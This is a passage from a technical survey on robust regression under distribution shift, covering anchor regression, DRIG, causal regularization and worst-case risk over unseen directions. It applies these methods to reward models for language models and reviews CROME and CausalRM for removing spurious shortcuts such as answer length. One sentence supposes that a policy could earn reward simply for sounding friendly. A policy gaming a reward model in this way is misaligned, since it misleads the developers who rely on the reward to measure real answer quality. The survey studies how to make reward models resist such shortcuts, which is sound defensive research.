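| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 12.2 | $t = 3.46$ |
| Invariant ($\gamma = \infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | – |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared the methods at a shift of 1.8. The error is lowest for $\gamma = 5$, at 4.28, even though 1.8 is well below the shift it is designed for, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The errors are 4.66 for least squares, 5 for the invariant weight and 6.24 for $\gamma = 0$.

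Partial stability can therefore give the lowest error in the worst case as well as on average. In the example from this report's first table, where shifts go up to 2, a weight of 1.2 has a worst-case error of 0.80, which is lower than the invariant model's. The table doesn't show this because its partially stable model has a weight of 1.5, which is too high for shifts of that size.

A second version of the theorem allows random shifts, and the same weight is then best on average if $T$ is the mean squared shift across deployments. With squared error, if only house style changes, a designer who averages over a prior on environments, as in the previous section's simulation, needs only the mean squared shift from that prior.

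### When to keep some of the proxy

For every finite $T$ the best weight is above 1, so it always helps to keep some of the weight on length that comes from its association with effort. Raising the weight by $d$ from its invariant value of 1 changes the error by $(T+2)d^2 - 4d$, which is negative when $d$ is small enough, however large $T$ is. The largest possible reduction in error is $4/(T+2)$, which is 1.33 for $T = 1$, 0.57 for $T = 5$ and only 0.04 for $T = 100$.

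Full invariance is optimal when the mean squared shift is infinite, because any weight other than 1 then gives infinite expected error. This can happen even if most shifts are small. Suppose the probability of a shift larger than $s$ is $1/s^2$ for every $s$ above 1. Half of all shifts are then below 1.41, and the $\gamma = 5$ model has lower error than the invariant one in eleven out of twelve deployments. Its expected error is still infinite because of the rare large shifts.

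No real answer is infinitely long, so this is an idealization. If shifts in this example can't exceed 100, the mean squared shift is about 10 and the best weight is 1.16, which still relies noticeably on effort. If the probability of a shift larger than $s$ falls only as $1/s$, with the same cap, the mean squared shift is 199 and the best weight is 1.01. In practice, the case for full invariance depends on how quickly large shifts become rare, and a designer who has seen a dozen changes of house style has little evidence about that.

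Underestimating $T$ also raises the error more than overestimating it does. A designer who plans for $T = 5$ when the true mean square is 100 gets an error 7.2 higher than necessary, while one who plans for 100 when the true value is 5 gets an error only 0.5 higher. In this example, overestimating the shift can never add more than 2 to the error, but there is no limit to how much underestimating it can add. A designer who is very unsure about $T$ should therefore lean toward invariance, even if the most likely shift is small.

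The theorem assumes that shifts are uncorrelated with the noise. When they are correlated, the invariant weight has another advantage. Suppose the least diligent writers pad their answers the most, so that the shift is $-\sqrt{5}\,H$. Its mean square is 5, as planned, but the error of the $\gamma = 5$ model is 6.62 instead of the 4.43 given by the theorem. The error is larger because the model treats padding as a sign of effort, and the answers with the least effort have the most padding. The invariant weight still has an error of 5, because its residual doesn't contain the shift.

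### Setting γ in practice

Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, describe $\gamma$ as a multiple of the variation already in the data. A value of 5 protects against shifts $\sqrt{5}$ times as large as those in training. So if house styles have typically changed answer length by 30 words, and the designer wants protection against a 90-word change, $\gamma$ should be 9.

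They also suggest choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation. The designer leaves out one environment at a time, fits the model to the others with various values of $\gamma$, and picks the value with the lowest worst-case error on the environments left out. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a less conservative version that minimizes a high quantile of the error instead of the maximum. They tried it on the bicycle-rental records from the previous section, treating each day as a separate level of the anchor. A $\gamma$ of about 2 minimized the 90th percentile of the daily error, reducing it by 10% compared with least squares. For the 5th percentile, which describes unusually predictable days, the best value was about 0.35.

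For normally distributed data, the $\gamma$ that minimizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the error across anchor values is exactly the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This formula gives 2.7 for the 90th percentile, not far from the value that worked best, but 0.004 for the 5th, which is much too low. *Anchor regression* recommends cross-validation over the formula for this reason.

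Cross-validation measures how much the training environments differ from one another, so it gives the right $\gamma$ only if deployment differs from them by a similar amount. No method that uses training data alone can avoid this assumption. Two companies could have identical records of past answers and ratings, but one will abolish house style next year and the other will introduce a style ten times as strong as any before. The best weight on length is 2 for the first company and 1.02 for the second, but any procedure that uses only the records must give both the same weight. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) say in *Causality-oriented robustness* that without test data the user has to choose $\gamma$ from domain expertise.

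Even unrated answers from deployment can help the designer choose the weight. In the example, the mean squared length of deployed answers is $T + 2$, so a value of 7 suggests $T = 5$ and a weight of 1.29. This works only if the designer knows that house style caused the change. If writers' effort had shifted instead, with the same effect on length, the best weight would be 2.71. A few rated answers from deployment would distinguish the two cases.

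Before settling on a value, the designer can fit the model at both ends, $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = \infty$. If the weights agree, every value in between gives the same weights, so the choice doesn't matter. The designer should also check how much data each environment contains, because noise in the estimated group averages limits the penalty's effect, as Londschien (2026) shows in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*. With equally large environments of 50 examples each, even an infinite $\gamma$ acts roughly like a $\gamma$ of 50.

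Each additional anchor adds shifts that the model must withstand. If those shifts never occur in deployment, the model loses accuracy without becoming safer.

### Shifts that are rare or change only the spread

Anchor regression measures the training shifts by their mean square, which can be a poor summary when large shifts are rare. Londschien's example has two features. In 90% of the training data the first feature shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both, so protecting against the rare shift of 3 requires $\gamma$ to be at least $9/0.9 = 10$. A $\gamma$ this large also protects against shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never shifted by more than 1 in training, and this reduces accuracy in the common environments.

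Londschien replaces the average of the squared group residuals with their average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a $\gamma$ of 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. The new penalty again equals an exact worst-case risk, over a set of shifts that fits the training shifts more closely. Minimizing the error in the worst environments would be different, because it would favor environments that are merely noisy. The paper also shows that the original theorem doesn't need Rothenhäusler and colleagues' assumption that the noise level is the same in every environment.

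A different problem arises when a shift changes the spread of a variable but not its average. Suppose half of the teams have no house style, while the other half follow one that lengthens some answers and shortens others, by an amount with mean zero and variance 1. The average residual is then zero in both groups for any weight on length, so the anchor regression penalty is also zero. The weight therefore stays at 1.8, the least-squares value for the pooled data, for every $\gamma$.

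Shen and colleagues' method, *distributional robustness via invariant gradients* (DRIG), compares the groups' whole errors instead of their average residuals. It needs a reference environment, labeled 0, where the noise and shifts are smaller than elsewhere in every direction. If $R_e(b)$ is the mean squared error in environment $e$, and the weights $\omega_e$ sum to one, DRIG minimizes

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

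At $\gamma = 0$, DRIG is least squares in the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalize any extra error outside the reference environment. When the two groups of teams above are weighted equally, DRIG at $\gamma = 10$ gives length a weight of 1.29, which is the right value for a mean squared shift of 5.

Under DRIG's own worst-case theorem, its objective equals the largest expected error over all deployments whose second moments are at most $S_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0)$, where $S_e$ is the matrix of second moments of the noise and shifts in environment $e$. When environments differ only in their averages, the result is the same as anchor regression. When they also differ in spread, DRIG covers shifts in more directions but, as Kostin and colleagues point out, only directions in which the training data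 varied.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in human cells, predicting one gene's activity from nine others. The training data included 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments in which experimenters had interfered with one of the ten genes. The researchers tested DRIG on environments with interference in other genes, using the 50 where least squares trained on the undisturbed cells did worst. DRIG's worst error fell as $\gamma$ rose to about 5, then leveled off, and was generally lower than anchor regression's. In a second test, DRIG was trained on 784 intensive care patients from four US regions and predicted the heart rates of 67 patients in a Boston hospital. It had a lower error than pooled least squares, even though the data violated the assumption about a reference environment. Anchor regression didn't improve on pooled least squares.

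The paper also describes DRIG-A, which sets $\gamma$ and the environment weights by matching second moments in a sample from deployment. A more flexible version, DRIG-A+, can also change the shape of the set of shifts. On the cell data, both beat the methods that used only training data once they had a fairly small number of labeled test cells.

### Two environments and fewer assumptions

Both theorems assume that linear equations generated the data. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and requires only that the features and target have finite second moments. It also needs two environments that differ, but neither has to be a reference environment.

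Their argument starts from the fact that a linear predictor's mean squared error depends only on the second moments of the features and the target. Any limit on those moments therefore limits the error. They set the limit at the average of the two environments' moments plus $\gamma/2$ times a version of their difference, adjusted so that it is never negative in any direction. The worst-case risk over all distributions within this limit is exactly

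$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_1(b) + R_2(b)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\, R_\Delta^+(b),$$

where $R_\Delta^+$ is the correspondingly adjusted difference between the two environments' errors. The best weights have a closed formula. They start at pooled least squares when $\gamma = 0$ and move toward a limit at which a small change in the weights would affect the error equally in both environments.

This limit can differ from the causal weights. In one of the paper's simulations, the second environment shifts both the target and the features. The causal weights are 1 and 0, but the limit is about 0.44 and $-0.92$, with most of the weight on a feature that is an effect of the target. The limit equals the causal weights only under further conditions, including that the target's average given its causes is the same in both environments.

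Weaker assumptions make the theorem easier to apply, but they give the designer less reason to expect a deployment to fall within the limit. Berarducci and colleagues used the same cell data as Shen and colleagues, with two training environments and 417 unseen test environments. By their approximate classification, 121 test environments were within the limit for $\gamma = 0$, another 77 were within the limit for the chosen $\gamma$ of 1.93, and more than half were outside both limits.

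With the full training data, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, usually by a small margin, while causal regularization had larger advantages in a few. When the researchers cut the training data to 100 cells per environment, least squares had the lower error in only 22.8%. They attribute this to sampling noise, which affects least squares more when data is scarce, so part of causal regularization's benefit in the small sample may have little to do with shifts. The full-sample result also helps in interpreting DRIG's success on the cell data. Shen and colleagues had selected the environments where ordinary prediction failed worst, but it was usually good enough across all the environments.

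The procedure Berarducci and colleagues use to choose $\gamma$ also doesn't measure how large a shift the designer should expect in deployment. They use cross-validation to pick the value that minimizes $R_\Delta^+$ on held-out data from the two training environments. Without sampling noise, this would always favor the largest $\gamma$ available, and in two of their simulations it did choose the largest value they tried. The procedure therefore measures how precisely the stable limit can be estimated from the data.

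Developers can add an anchor or DRIG penalty to the training loss of a reward model, which is a large neural network. But Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the theorems connecting $\gamma$ to a shift size hold only for linear models. Their method allows nonlinear predictors and needs only one training environment. It reweights the training examples according to the model's predictions and penalizes the model if its average error changes. The guarantee covers changes in how common different inputs are, as long as the relationship between inputs and target stays the same. A new house style would break that condition, because it changes what a given length implies about effort. Yang and colleagues therefore combine their penalty with DRIG when several environments are available, and on the cell data the combination had the lowest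 worst-case error in most settings.

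## Shifts in directions that training never showed

The weights in the previous section are optimal only if deployment shifts the same variables that shifted in training. If it shifts a different variable, a weight chosen for safety can do worse than an ordinary least-squares fit, even when the shift is small.

### When the hidden cause shifts

*Anchor regression* includes a second example, in which the shift acts on the hidden cause. In terms of length and effort, suppose the company changes how hard its writers work, perhaps by giving some teams more time per answer, and leaves house style alone. The anchor $A$ then enters the equation for effort instead of the one for length:

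$$H = A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

After a shift of size $t$ in effort, a model with weight $b$ on length has an expected squared error of

$$(3-b)^2(1+t^2) + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

| Method | Weight on length | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1$ | Error at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 2.33 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 7.22 |
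| $\gamma = 5$ | 2.71 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.76 |
| True effect of length | 1 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 41.00 |

The true effect of length on the rating is still 1, but a model that uses this weight has the largest error at every shift size, including zero. *Anchor regression* reports the same ranking. When writers try harder, their answers become both longer and better, and length is the model's only evidence of that effort. A weight of 1 accounts only for the effect of length itself.

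As the previous section noted, a large $\gamma$ pushes the weight $b$ toward 3, where the residual is invariant to effort but not to house style. No weight makes it invariant to both, because a style shift $s$ and an effort shift $h$ together add $(1-b)s + (3-b)h$ to the residual.

The $\gamma = 5$ model does well in the table because effort varied in its training data. If only house style had varied, the same method would have given a weight of 1.29, and its error would grow by $2.94\,t^2$ after a shift in effort, instead of $0.08\,t^2$. Least squares on the same data would have given a weight of 1.67, and its error would grow by $1.78\,t^2$. The extra protection against house style would therefore have made the model more vulnerable to a shift in effort than least squares.

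### What training can reveal about each direction

Kostin and colleagues study a related problem, in which hidden causes stay put but deployment shifts features that never shifted in training. In environment $e$, the features and the target follow

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\star\top} X_e + \xi.$$

Here $A_e$ is the shift, $\beta^\star$ contains the true effect of each feature, and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are noise. The two may be correlated, because a hidden cause such as effort can affect both the features and the target. A reference environment, labeled 0, has no shift.

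A designer can estimate the average product of the features and the target in each environment. Writing $\Sigma_\eta$ for the covariance of $\eta$ and $\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$ for its covariance with $\xi$, these averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[X_0 Y_0] = \Sigma_\eta \beta^\star + \Sigma_{\eta,\xi}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_e Y_e] = \big(\mathbb{E}[A_e A_e^\top] + \Sigma_\eta\big)\beta^\star + \Sigma_{\eta,\xi}.$$

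Subtracting the first from the second cancels the unknown influence of the hidden cause and leaves $\mathbb{E}[A_e A_e^\top]\,\beta^\star$. This gives the true effects only along directions in which $A_e$ varied, called the *seen directions*. The comparison gives no information about the true effects along the *unseen directions*, which are those at right angles to all the seen ones.

Suppose the reward model in the earlier example, where house style shifts length, has a second feature, the warmth of an answer's tone. Let warmth be $X_2 = H + \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1, so that careful writers also tend to sound warmer. Suppose also that raters don't care about warmth itself and that no house style has ever changed it. The designer can learn from the style changes that the true effect of length is 1, but the training data are consistent with any effect of warmth.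 Raters might like warmth while warm answers tend to have some unrecorded fault, or dislike it while warm answers tend to have some unrecorded merit. With the right amount of fault or merit, either explanation fits the training data exactly as well as the truth does.

Kostin and colleagues call such models *observationally equivalent* and write $\Theta_{\text{eq}}$ for the set of them. The differences between them matter once the company tells its writers to sound friendlier, because ratings would rise under some of the models and fall under others. A predictor's worst-case risk also depends on which model is true. The training data can only narrow that risk to a range of values, which makes it *partially identifiable*.

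### The worst case over every model that fits

Since the designer can't tell which of these models is true, Kostin and colleagues take the worst case twice, over the models that fit the training data and then over the deployments possible under each:

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rob}}(b) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{eq}}} \ \sup_{\mathbb{P} \in \mathcal{P}(\theta)} \mathcal{R}(b; \mathbb{P}).$$

They call this the *worst-case robust risk*. For it to be finite, the designer has to assume some limit on the true effects, so they require the length of the vector $\beta^\star$ to be at most a constant $C$. They also split the cap on deployment shifts into a seen part and an unseen part, $M = \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' R R^\top$. Their main theorem then gives the risk exactly:

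$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rob}}(b) = \mathcal{R}_0(b) + \gamma\,(\beta^S - b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}\,(\beta^S - b) + \gamma'\big(C_{\text{ker}} + \|R^\top b\|\big)^2.$$

Kostin and colleagues call the three terms the reference risk, the invariance term and the non-identifiability term.

- $\mathcal{R}_0(b)$ is the error of weights $b$ in the reference environment.
- $\beta^S$ is the part of the true effects that lies along seen directions, which the designer can learn. The invariance term penalizes weights that differ from it, as in anchor regression, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the seen shifts.
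- The columns of $R$ are the unseen directions in which deployment might shift, and $\gamma'$ is the largest mean squared shift along them.
- $\|R^\top b\|$ is the size of the model's own weights along those directions.
- $C_{\text{ker}} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^S\|^2}$ is the largest effect that the unseen directions could have, given the limit $C$ and what the designer has already learned.

The last term adds $C_{\text{ker}}$ to the model's weight because the two may have opposite signs. When warmth increases by one unit, the rating changes by warmth's true effect and the model's score changes by its weight on warmth, so the error is the difference between these changes. If the model rewards warmth and raters dislike it, the error can be as large as the sum of $C_{\text{ker}}$ and the model's weight.

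In the example, let $C = \sqrt{2}$. The true effect of length is 1, so $C_{\text{ker}} = 1$, and the effect of warmth is between $-1$ and 1. The table gives the worst-case risk when the squared shift in length can reach 5 and warmth shifts by various amounts.

| Method | Weight on length | Weight on warmth | Risk at $\gamma'=0$ | Risk at $\gamma'=1$ | Risk at $\gamma'=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
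| Least squares | 1.40 | 0.80 | 3.24 | 6.48 | 16.20 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 1.15 | 0.92 | 2.85 | 6.54 | 17.64 |
| Invariant to house style | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 19.00 |
| Best achievable | 1.15 to 1.29 | 0.92 to 0 | 2.85 | 5.25 | 8.43 |

If warmth never shifts, the best achievable risk is 2.33 when house style does not shift either, and it levels off as shifts in house style get larger, never exceeding 3. If warmth does shift, the best achievable risk keeps growing, and for large shifts it grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. No choice of weights can prevent this, because the rating may depend on warmth in a way that the designer has had no chance to observe.

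The best weight on warmth falls steadily as the possible shift gets larger. It is 0.92 at $\gamma' = 0$, 0.25 at $\gamma' = 1$, and zero once $\gamma'$ reaches about 1.71. Kostin and colleagues call giving warmth zero weight *abstaining* in the unseen direction. The model still scores every answer but ignores warmth. The risk still rises by $C_{\text{ker}}^2$ for each unit of $\gamma'$, so abstaining is not the same as invariance. It is the best choice only because any weight, positive or negative, could have the wrong sign. In general, the less a designer knows about an unseen effect, the smaller the shift at which abstaining becomes the best choice. In this example, doubling $C_{\text{ker}}$ halves the shift at which the weight reaches zero.

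Anchor regression and least squares lack this safeguard. Each unit of $\gamma'$ raises the risk by 3.24 for least squares, 3.70 for anchor regression and 1 for a model that abstains. Anchor regression does worse than least squares because its penalty applies only to length. A larger penalty reduces the weight that length gets as a proxy for effort, but warmth is also a sign of effort, so the model relies more on warmth. The model that is fully invariant to house style has the highest weight on warmth and the highest risk when warmth shifts.

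Kostin and colleagues prove that anchor regression is optimal in the limit of very small unseen shifts. For large unseen shifts, its risk generally grows faster than the best achievable risk, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The exception is when hidden causes create no misleading association along the unseen directions. If all deployment shifts are in new directions, the risks of anchor regression and least squares grow at the same rate.

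Their simulations had 15 features and seven training environments, including the reference environment. The other six each shifted the average of the features in a random direction, so nine directions remained unseen. The researchers set the true effects to the most damaging values that fitted the training data. When deployment shifted only in seen directions, the error of least squares grew linearly with $\gamma$, while the errors of anchor regression and the new method leveled off. When deployment also shifted in two of the unseen directions, all three errors grew linearly, but the errors of least squares and anchor regression grew much faster than that of the new method. The new method's error stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

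### A test on gene activity

Kostin and colleagues also tested the methods on data from 162,751 cells. Experimenters had suppressed a single gene in some of these cells. Kostin and colleagues chose 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells, and they predicted each gene's activity from the activity levels of the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

Each training set combined 10,691 undisturbed cells with 20 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three feature genes. The test sets mixed other cells that had the same gene suppressed with cells that had one of the other two feature genes suppressed. These unfamiliar cells made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the mix. Three training sets for each target and four mixes gave 12 combinations per problem and 336 in all. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift. In the mildest tests they kept only the 10%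 of suppressed cells closest to the undisturbed average, and in the strongest they kept 90%.

With no unfamiliar cells, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error. Once a third of the test cells were unfamiliar, both did worse than least squares. The new method did better than either, and its lead grew with the share of unfamiliar cells. Its error also stayed fairly steady as the shifts got stronger, while those of the older invariance methods rose considerably. Anchor regression also falls behind least squares in the warmth example, where its risk is lower than that of least squares at $\gamma' = 0$ and slightly higher at $\gamma' = 1$.

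The researchers set $\gamma$ to 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and their own method, and $C_{\text{ker}}$ to 1. With such a heavy penalty, their method probably gave little weight to the two genes that hadn't varied in training. Its success suggests that those genes' correlations with the target became unreliable once experimenters suppressed the genes, which is plausible when an intervention acts directly on a feature.

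Such interventions may be uncommon when deployment only moves to another population. Nastl and Hardt found that using every feature kept its advantage across their 16 tasks, even when they allowed for mistakes in classifying single features. Abstaining in every unseen direction would probably have reduced accuracy on those tasks for little benefit. Abstaining makes more sense when a designer has reason to expect something to change a feature without changing whatever made it informative. An instruction to sound friendlier is one example, and a policy that earns reward for sounding friendly could be another.

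### Which attributes to vary in preference data

Someone who builds a reward model therefore needs to know which attributes of the answers changed in the preference data for reasons unrelated to the answers' other merits. Even in a large dataset with answers of every length and tone, most of that variation belongs to $\eta$, because it comes from the writers and the prompts and may be correlated with hidden merits. A direction is seen only if it has variation of the kind in $A_e$, which the company could create by assigning a style guide to teams at random, or by rewriting answers in a warmer tone and changing nothing else.

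Suppose the company varies warmth and finds that its true effect is zero. With squared shifts of up to 5 in length and 4 in warmth, the best achievable risk falls from 8.43 to 3.93, and it can't exceed 5 however large the shifts in either feature become. The designer can then set warmth's weight by the size of the expected shift, as in the previous section, instead of having to choose between relying on warmth and ignoring it.

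Covering every attribute this way would take many experiments, because an environment that changes only the average of the features adds at most one seen direction. A reward model that depends on a hundred attributes therefore needs at least a hundred distinct changes. The designer also learns less when attributes change together. If every style guide that lengthens answers by one unit also adds one unit of headings, the designer learns only the combined effect of the two. Suppose that effect is 1 and all of it comes from length. The identifiable part, $\beta^S$, gives half a point each to length and headings, and a later guide that adds headings without adding length would move answers partly in an unseen direction.

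Kostin and colleagues suggest using their framework to choose the next experiment. The designer calculates which true effects would be most damaging for the current model, then runs the intervention that would expose them. For a reward model, this would mean starting with heavily weighted attributes that no one has deliberately varied.

Unrated answers from deployment help the designer set the size of the expected shift and check, before paying for any ratings, whether the shifts run in seen directions. They don't show how raters would respond to the new answers. If the designer doesn't know where deployment will shift, the cautious option is to treat every unseen direction as possible. If the shifts might also be large, the best model under that assumption uses only the attributes that designers have varied on purpose. For text, that would exclude most of what makes an answer good or bad,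 so the designer needs a reason to assume that certain attributes won't shift.

### Where the linear theory stops

A neural reward model takes text as input rather than a short list of features, so what counts as a direction depends on how the model represents the text. Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to cases where a suitable map turns the inputs into a few underlying variables that shift linearly. They leave nonlinear relationships to future work, along with classification, which includes predicting which of two answers a rater will prefer.

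Assuming linearity also makes the directions seen in training look safer than they are. In a linear model, each unit of shift has the same effect, so the designer can measure the effect with small shifts and extrapolate to large ones. But real raters might like a response more when it is a hundred words longer and less when it is a thousand words longer. The preference data would then include changes in length but none that large, and the risk might not level off as the theorem predicts.

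The theory also excludes shifts in hidden causes and in the target, because the calculation that identifies the true effects works only if every shift acts on the features. It therefore doesn't cover the change in effort described at the start of this section, or a change in what raters like. The designer also has to set the limit $C$ by judgment, as with the maximum shift size. The true risk can exceed the calculated worst case if $C$ is too low, while the model doesn't use features that it could have used safely if $C$ is too high.

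## Removing shortcuts from reward models

To make a neural reward model rely less on length, developers have to change its training data or its loss, because the model takes text as input and has no single weight on length that they could lower. Some methods are designed to make the model invariant to *spurious attributes*, which accompany good answers without making them good. Developers either name these attributes or train the model to separate them out. Other methods are designed to keep the model accurate on every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, without specifying which attributes might shift.

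### What preference labels can't identify

Developers can't identify spurious attributes from preference data alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why by treating each comparison as an experiment, in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. The goal is to predict choices between answers that nobody has rated, such as a shortened version of a rated answer. Existing ratings support such predictions under three assumptions. A recorded choice must match the one the rater would make whenever shown that comparison. Raters' tastes must not affect which comparisons they see. And every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of occurring, a condition called *positivity*.

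No dataset comes close to covering every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken the third assumption. They suppose that a few underlying features, such as truthfulness and completeness, fully determine the ratings, and require only that every combination of these features can occur. Real data can come close to violating even this weaker assumption. For example, answers that are both complete and succinct are rare because complete answers usually need some elaboration.

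Suppose a rater's strength of preference is $a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between two answers in completeness and in length. If the two differences are always equal, the probability that the rater picks the first answer is $\sigma((a+b)\,d_1)$. The data then determine $a+b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately, so a model that rewards only length fits as well as one that rewards only completeness. If the correlation is high but not perfect, enough data will separate the two weights, but the amount needed grows quickly as the correlation approaches 1. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of $c$ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-c^2)$, which is 1.7 for $c = 0.63$ and 50 for $c = 0.99$.

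In the experiment described earlier, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in data from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. A reward model trained at a similar correlation of 0.6 was 8.1 points less accurate on examples where the correlation was negative.

The second assumption fails when people rate answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon, so a reward model may learn that jargon suits those topics, whoever is asking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with a dataset in which raters judged answers to some prompts for helpfulness and answers to others for harmlessness. When the type of prompt always matched the rater's objective in training, three reward models each scored just under 55% on comparisons where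 the two didn't match. Accuracy rose when the training data included some mismatches.

If hurried raters like long answers, even an ideal experiment that lengthens answers at random will show that length causes higher ratings. Whether length should count depends on what the developer wants, and more ratings of the same kind won't settle that.

### Rewriting answers one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, get this judgment from another language model. Their method, CROME, assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and on a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. Everything else about the answer counts as spurious, and developers don't have to list it. The method has four steps:

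1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names five causal attributes.
2. The same model rewrites answers from the preference data so that they become better or worse on one attribute and otherwise change as little as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a new pair with a known winner.
3. The developers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
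4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developers keep the ones it gets wrong or is unsure about. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

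The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments, adds 0.69 to the loss for a tied pair with equal scores and 1.13 for a tied pair whose scores are two points apart.

The ties are meant to correct side effects of the rewriting. Suppose the language model makes an answer about photosynthesis clearer but also longer. From the new pair, the reward model learns to prefer longer answers as well as clearer ones. If the same two answers are paired with a question about tax law, both are useless, and the tie teaches the reward model that length alone earns nothing. But the reward model could instead learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score and still favor length among relevant ones.

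Srivastava and colleagues' comparison suggests that the gap matters. They also tried ties in which the language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style, so both answers respond to the original question. The unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The matched-content ties did best on reWordBench, which tests invariance more directly. It alters RewardBench in ways that mostly preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant code. Both kinds of tie did better than training without ties.

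The theory behind CROME also depends on clean rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. That would explain how a method could protect against shortcuts nobody has listed. But one of the conditions is that changing a causal attribute, such as completeness, never changes a spurious one, such as length, and more complete answers are usually longer.

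With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model that reads both answers together, and from 79.1% to 85.5% for one that scores each answer separately. Accuracy on safety comparisons improved most, by 9.7 and 14.8 points respectively. On the hardest chat comparisons, the separate-scoring model reached 65.8%, below the 69.2% of RRM, an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts to the training data.

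Some of the improvement probably comes from how well Gemini identifies what makes an answer good. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, named the attributes and wrote the new pairs, the gain on reWordBench over ordinary training fell from 12.7 points to 7.9. CROME therefore relies on information from a second model, not just preference data, to address the identification problem, and any errors in that model's judgments of quality will enter the reward.

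### Splitting the model's representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to find the spurious attributes without outside judgments. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the *embedding* $h$, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and an answer. An encoder turns $h$ into two shorter lists, $z^c$ for causal factors and $z^n$ for non-causal ones. The reward is a linear function of $z^c$ alone. Training then combines several objectives:

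- The usual preference loss makes $z^c$ predict which answer people chose.
- A penalty on the amount of information in $z^c$ discourages it from holding more than it needs, and a similar penalty applies to $z^n$.
- A decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z^c$ and $z^n$ together, so the encoder can't simply throw information away.
- A second predictor, the *adversary*, learns to predict preferences from $z^n$, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder.

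In symbols, with $L_{\text{adv}}$ as the adversary's loss, training solves

$$\min_{\text{encoder, heads}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\text{KL}_c + \lambda_r L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_n\,\text{KL}_n - \lambda_a L_{\text{adv}},$$

where the two KL terms are the information penalties and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's error.

It isn't clear why this should remove shortcuts. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length predicts preferences, and the adversary's loss pushes it out of $z^n$. The decoder still needs length to rebuild $h$, so length has to go into $z^c$, where the reward can use it. Only the information penalty on $z^c$ works against this. It can remove length if $z^c$ already contains enough about quality to make length redundant, but it doesn't separate out shortcuts that predict preferences well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also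 use an adversary, but theirs predicts the rater's objective from the same representation that produces the reward, so it targets a known source of confounding and needs a label for that source.

CausalRM nevertheless resisted a strong artificial shortcut. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. They then tested the reward models on comparisons where the phrase appeared in 30% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it no longer indicated which answer was preferred. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% when trained and tested on clean data to 59.2% with the shortcut, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%.

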